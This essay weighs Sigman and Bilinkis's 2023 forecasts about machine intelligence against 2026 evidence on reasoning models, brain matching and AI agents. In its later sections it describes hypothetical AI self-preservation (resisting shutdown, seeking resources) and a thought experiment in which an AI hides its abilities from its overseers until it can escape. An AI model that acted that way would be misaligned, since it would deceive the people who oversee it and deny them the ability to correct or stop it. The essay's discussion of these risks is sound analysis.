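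In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues tested whether problems that require more thinking from people also require more from reasoning models. Across seven kinds of task, the number of tokens the models wrote predicted how long people took. MIT News described this as a similar "cost of thinking". Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the length of the reasoning might contribute little to solving the problems. They made one of the models reason for longer, for less time or not at all, and its accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. It also wrote about as much when adding single-digit numbers as when adding double-digit ones, which take people longer. They suggest that models may have learned to write more about problems that look hard because their training examples were longer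 for such problems.

For *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) chose problems whose form doesn't show how hard they are. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The likelier explanation, which the solver has to choose, is that his phone rang during a performance. Arthur gave 160 such problems to seven reasoning models and 120 people, each of whom answered 40. After allowing for problem length, the correlation between the time people took and the number of tokens a model used ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 30% of the remaining variation. A model without special training in reasoning reached 0.20, which was not reliably different from the result for the comparable reasoning model.

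The errors matched more closely. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Other studies found limits to the similarity in effort. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with made-up words, and in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), giving two OpenAI models a larger reasoning budget did not change how well they matched people. I think the evidence favours shared difficulties over a shared mechanism. Some problems are hard for both people and models, but the human Turing machine may still work quite differently from a transformer.

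### Matching models to brain recordings

Researchers can also look for similarities between brain activity and a language model's internal numbers. They record brain activity in people reading or hearing sentences, give the model the same sentences, and fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's numbers. They then test the formula on other sentences.

In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared language models of eight sizes with the brain's language network, at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens. According to Arthur's summary, the match followed the models' grasp of formal linguistic rules more than their world knowledge or reasoning. This fits brain scans of people, which show that the language network is largely separate from the regions active in mathematics and unfamiliar problems. Evidence from patients with aphasia, who have lost some of their language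 through brain damage, also suggests that logical reasoning does not depend on the language network. A language model uses one network for language, mathematics and reasoning, so a good match with the brain's language network would not show that the model reasons like a person.

The main objection is that a formula can predict brain activity for the wrong reason. Vankov and colleagues cite vision research in which networks appeared to match the brain's recognition of objects, but the predictions relied largely on the backgrounds of the pictures. Sentence length could mislead researchers in the same way if both the brain's response and the model's numbers vary with it. Testing the same sentences throughout training is a partial safeguard, because their length stays the same while the match changes. For a stronger test, researchers could change one feature of the sentences at a time and check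 whether the brain and the model respond alike.

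## The forecast of a more intelligent species, checked in late 2026

A machine does not have to work like a brain to outperform one. Bilinkis illustrated this with the history of flight in a 2023 podcast interview, Multiverses' *Santiago Bilinkis — Artificial Intelligence*. Inventors had little success imitating birds. They built good aircraft only once they understood the physics of flight, and those aircraft fly faster and further than birds but look nothing like them. The differences between brains and language models are therefore not evidence against Sigman and Bilinkis's boldest forecast, that machines will become more intelligent than people.

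### What the authors expected in 2023

In chapter 11, "Entre la utopía y la distopía" ("Between Utopia and Dystopia"), Sigman and Bilinkis write that the most intelligent species sets the rules. Machines may follow human instructions in their "childhood", they write, but at some point machines will "seguramente" (somewhere between "probably" and "surely") be the most intelligent species on the planet, and then they will set the rules. In the authors' view, the critical moment comes when an AI can redesign its own neural network, improve its training methods and rewrite its code.

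Sigman sounded more certain when he spoke to Martínez Ron that October. He said we know this will happen, but that does not make it imminent. He said AI could not yet write a book like theirs, though it might in two, five or ten years. He thought a person might one day ask for the film they wanted to see and receive it.

On the podcast, Bilinkis said he thought people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), perhaps in five years and perhaps in 50. AGI is usually defined as a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. He argued that nothing in physics forbids it and that people have already built machines that move faster, see further and remember more than they do. This is a good argument that AGI is possible, but not evidence of when people will build it. Bilinkis also said he could not conceive of AGI without consciousness, which the usual definition doesn't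 require and nobody knows how to test for.

He doubted that more data and computing power alone would take AI much further. He thought ChatGPT was a sudden jump that people might mistake for the start of faster progress. He suggested that the next jump could come from giving AI a body. Even so, he had a hunch that everything would be different in two years.

### AI that improves AI

The critical moment described in chapter 11 has come closer since 2023. AI companies now use agents to write code and carry out some of their research. Agents are AI systems that plan, use tools and correct their own mistakes.

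This is part of what Sigman and Bilinkis describe, but the companies' staff still decide what to work on, and an agent that finds a better training method improves a later model rather than its own weights.

How much the agents speed up research depends on how much work they leave for people. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and agents do 50 hours' worth of the work almost instantly. People still need 50 hours for the rest, so the project goes about twice as fast. If agents take over a share *s* of the work and the rest goes at its old pace, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

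| Share of the work that agents take over | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The shares are hypothetical, and the formula is a simplification. It leaves out the time needed to find out which of the agents' attempts failed, and the help agents can give with tasks they cannot finish alone. The pattern matters more than the exact numbers. Raising the share from 25% to 50% makes the project one and a half times as fast, while raising it from 90% to 99% makes it ten times as fast. Research could therefore speed up modestly for some time and then very sharply, if agents learn to do the last and hardest parts.

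As of late 2026, the critical moment has not arrived, because people still direct the work. AGI has not arrived either, and the earliest date in Bilinkis's range is 2028. But Sigman's distinction between certain and imminent is less reassuring than it was in 2023, because agents now do some of the research behind the next models.

### Original ideas, books and films

Sigman and Bilinkis say that machines can generate original ideas (page 47, quoted by Miranda Baires). In 2023 a sceptic could reply that language models only rearranged what people had written. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this objection because they have no published solutions to rearrange.

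By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Sigman and Bilinkis's claim about original ideas was generous when they made it, but it is now plainly right, at least in mathematics.

But mathematics, like chess, has clear results. A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check it. No such check exists for a book, so Sigman's forecast about books is harder to score. His shortest interval ended in October 2025 and his longest runs until October 2033. A program can reach the length of a book by writing one chapter after another, but Sigman's standard was a book with a particular person's ideas and style. Readers have to judge whether a text meets that standard, ideally without knowing who or what wrote it.

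His version is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the person supplies the information and the ideas. Sigman himself raised the problem of authorship when he asked who built Chartres Cathedral, and whether the person who laid the last stone was its author. Bilinkis was more willing to concede the quality of the prose, saying on the podcast that ChatGPT could perhaps already write better than he did. He said he had avoided using it because he wanted the book to be his own.

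Sigman set no date for his forecast of films made on request. Google's Veo 3, a video model released in May 2025, made eight-second clips with sound. A 90-minute film would need 675 of them, with the same characters throughout and a coherent story. Video models have had a year and a half to improve since then, so those clips are only a starting point for judging the forecast.

### What Bilinkis says now

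Bilinkis's 2026 statements are his own, not the book's. In June he spoke to more than 4,000 young professionals and entrepreneurs in Buenos Aires. Ensinck's *Advertencia de Bilinkis* (2026) reports that he no longer saw any sense in using AI just to ask questions in a chat. He dated the real change to the end of 2025, when agents and tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code arrived, and warned that if generative AI kills jobs, agents will kill start-ups. He made a similar point about chatbots on a streaming show, where he also explained the most dangerous side of AI, according to Gallardo's *¿Cómo la IA podría matarnos a todos?*

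His 2023 hunch was about right by his own reckoning, since the change he describes came roughly two years later. But the agents he now talks about have no bodies and work through computers, so his guess about the source of the change was wrong.

In October, Bilinkis called AI the most important technological change in history, said it makes planning difficult for companies, and expressed enthusiasm for advances in biotechnology and longevity (Fleiderman, 2026, *Bilinkis sobre la IA*). He told Bartaburu (2026), in *La tecnología avanza a una velocidad*, that human institutions cannot keep up with the speed of technology. By the end of the month, he was saying that he could not imagine the world in two years' time and would not want to be in our children's place (Aponte, 2026, *No quisiera estar en el lugar de nuestros hijos*).

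He has a point about the pace of change. He dates the arrival of agents to the end of 2025, so a company that drew up a three-year plan in 2024 could hardly have allowed for them. But the two parts of his last remark are in tension, since someone who cannot imagine the world of 2028 has good reason to worry about it and little reason to be confident that it will be worse.

In November he returned to the claim from chapter 11. Hadad (2026), in *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros, es ridículo*, quotes him as saying that it is ridiculous to think people would set the rules for a creature more intelligent than themselves. He also argued that society still has time to debate limits on AI and called for regulation. These positions are compatible if the regulation applies to companies. A government can tell a company what it may build and which tests it must run first,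 whatever a future machine might later do. "Ridiculous" is too strong, because people train the machine before it surpasses them and so have some influence over its goals.

Sigman was still presenting the book in 2025, at a Hay Festival event in Medellín (*Mariano Sigman in conversation with Claudia Aponte*, 2025). His more recent views on the forecast are less well documented. Bilinkis's warnings are not evidence that Sigman shares them or that the two now disagree.

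### What human dominance can tell us about AI

Sigman and Bilinkis base their case for worry on what people have done to other animals. In Miranda Baires's summary of page 60, humans are not especially fast, strong or resilient, so intelligence must be what allowed them to rule other species. Sigman and Bilinkis write that people are therefore right to fear anything that surpasses them, because it may decide whether they go loose, on leashes or in cages.

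Human history supports part of this. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, and can destroy a forest without ill will towards the animals in it. Control does not require force either. Bilinkis pointed out on the podcast that people catch animals with traps, and he thought a clever machine would do better to make people fall in love with it than to attack them. La Capital's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) reports that Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in October that he expects people will one day fail to understand some of what AI says, as rats fail to understand prime numbers.

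But intelligence was not enough by itself, as Bilinkis explained on the podcast with another idea from the book. A baby from 10,000 years ago, raised today, would be indistinguishable from other children, so the people of that time were as intelligent as we are. They lacked the culture built up since. A modern adult sent back to their world with a phone would last about a week. Human power over other species therefore comes from accumulated knowledge, tools and cooperation as well as individual intelligence. This weakens the argument that a more intelligent species would end up in charge, but it is less reassuring about language models than it might seem, because they learn from a large part of that accumulated culture during training.

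Human rule is also patchy. People are far more intelligent than rats and cockroaches and have not managed to set the rules for either.

A deeper difficulty is that AI systems did not evolve. Natural selection favoured animals that competed for food, territory and mates, and humans inherited such drives. A network's goals come from its training, and a program that is superb at proving theorems need not have any drive to seek territory. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that a capable system would have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off whatever its goal, because both would help it succeed. Training is also an imprecise way to set goals, as the o3 experiments showed. Miranda Baires notes that Sigman and Bilinkis cite Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them, and warn that nobody can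 guarantee an AGI would follow these laws. Part of the reason is that engineers cannot insert a law into a neural network's billions of weights as they would add a line to an ordinary program. They can only reward behaviour that fits the law and hope that the network has learned the law itself.

AI also reproduces differently. Sigman told Martínez Ron that an AI able to make copies of itself, with differences that made them fitter, would begin to resemble a species. That describes evolution fairly, but in 2026 companies decide which models to train, copy and retire, which is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. A company can also retrain a model or shut it down, and the model runs on chips and electricity that people supply. How well these controls protect people depends on the company, which may be slow to stop a profitable system while its rivals keep theirs running. Every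 copy of a model also has the same weights, whereas members of a species differ and compete with one another. A company can therefore correct all the copies at once, but any fault it misses will be in all of them.

Sigman and Bilinkis could grant most of this and drop the word "species". Their point depends only on AI having superior ability and some autonomy. Sigman described that autonomy in the same interview, saying that a pencil does not decide to write and a bomb does not decide to go off, whereas an AI makes its own decisions within the limits of its programming. A system that plans better than people and acts without waiting for them could take decisions away from them, however it came into being. This reply shows that people could lose control. To show that people would suffer as a result, Sigman and Bilinkis also need the system's goals to differ from human ones, and people to miss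 the difference or fail to correct it in time.

The book has a thought experiment, which Bilinkis retold on the podcast, about how people might fail to notice a more intelligent species. A person wakes up in a prison without knowing why. The wise course is to pretend to be asleep, watch how the guards open the doors and act only once they have a plan. A conscious computer that saw people as a threat might hide its abilities in the same way. Even a system without consciousness might have reason to conceal its goals if it could predict the consequences of revealing them. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore limited evidence about how a stronger one would behave.

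Bilinkis also offered a reason for hope, which he said is in the book too. He said AI is not an alien technology, because people are making it, and it may feel towards them as children do towards parents or as former colonies do towards their former rulers. He observed that Argentina still has a special tie to Spain, and the United States to Britain. The comparison supports the hope that AI will feel affection for people, but not that people will keep setting the rules, since Argentina and the United States both fought wars of independence before those friendly ties developed.
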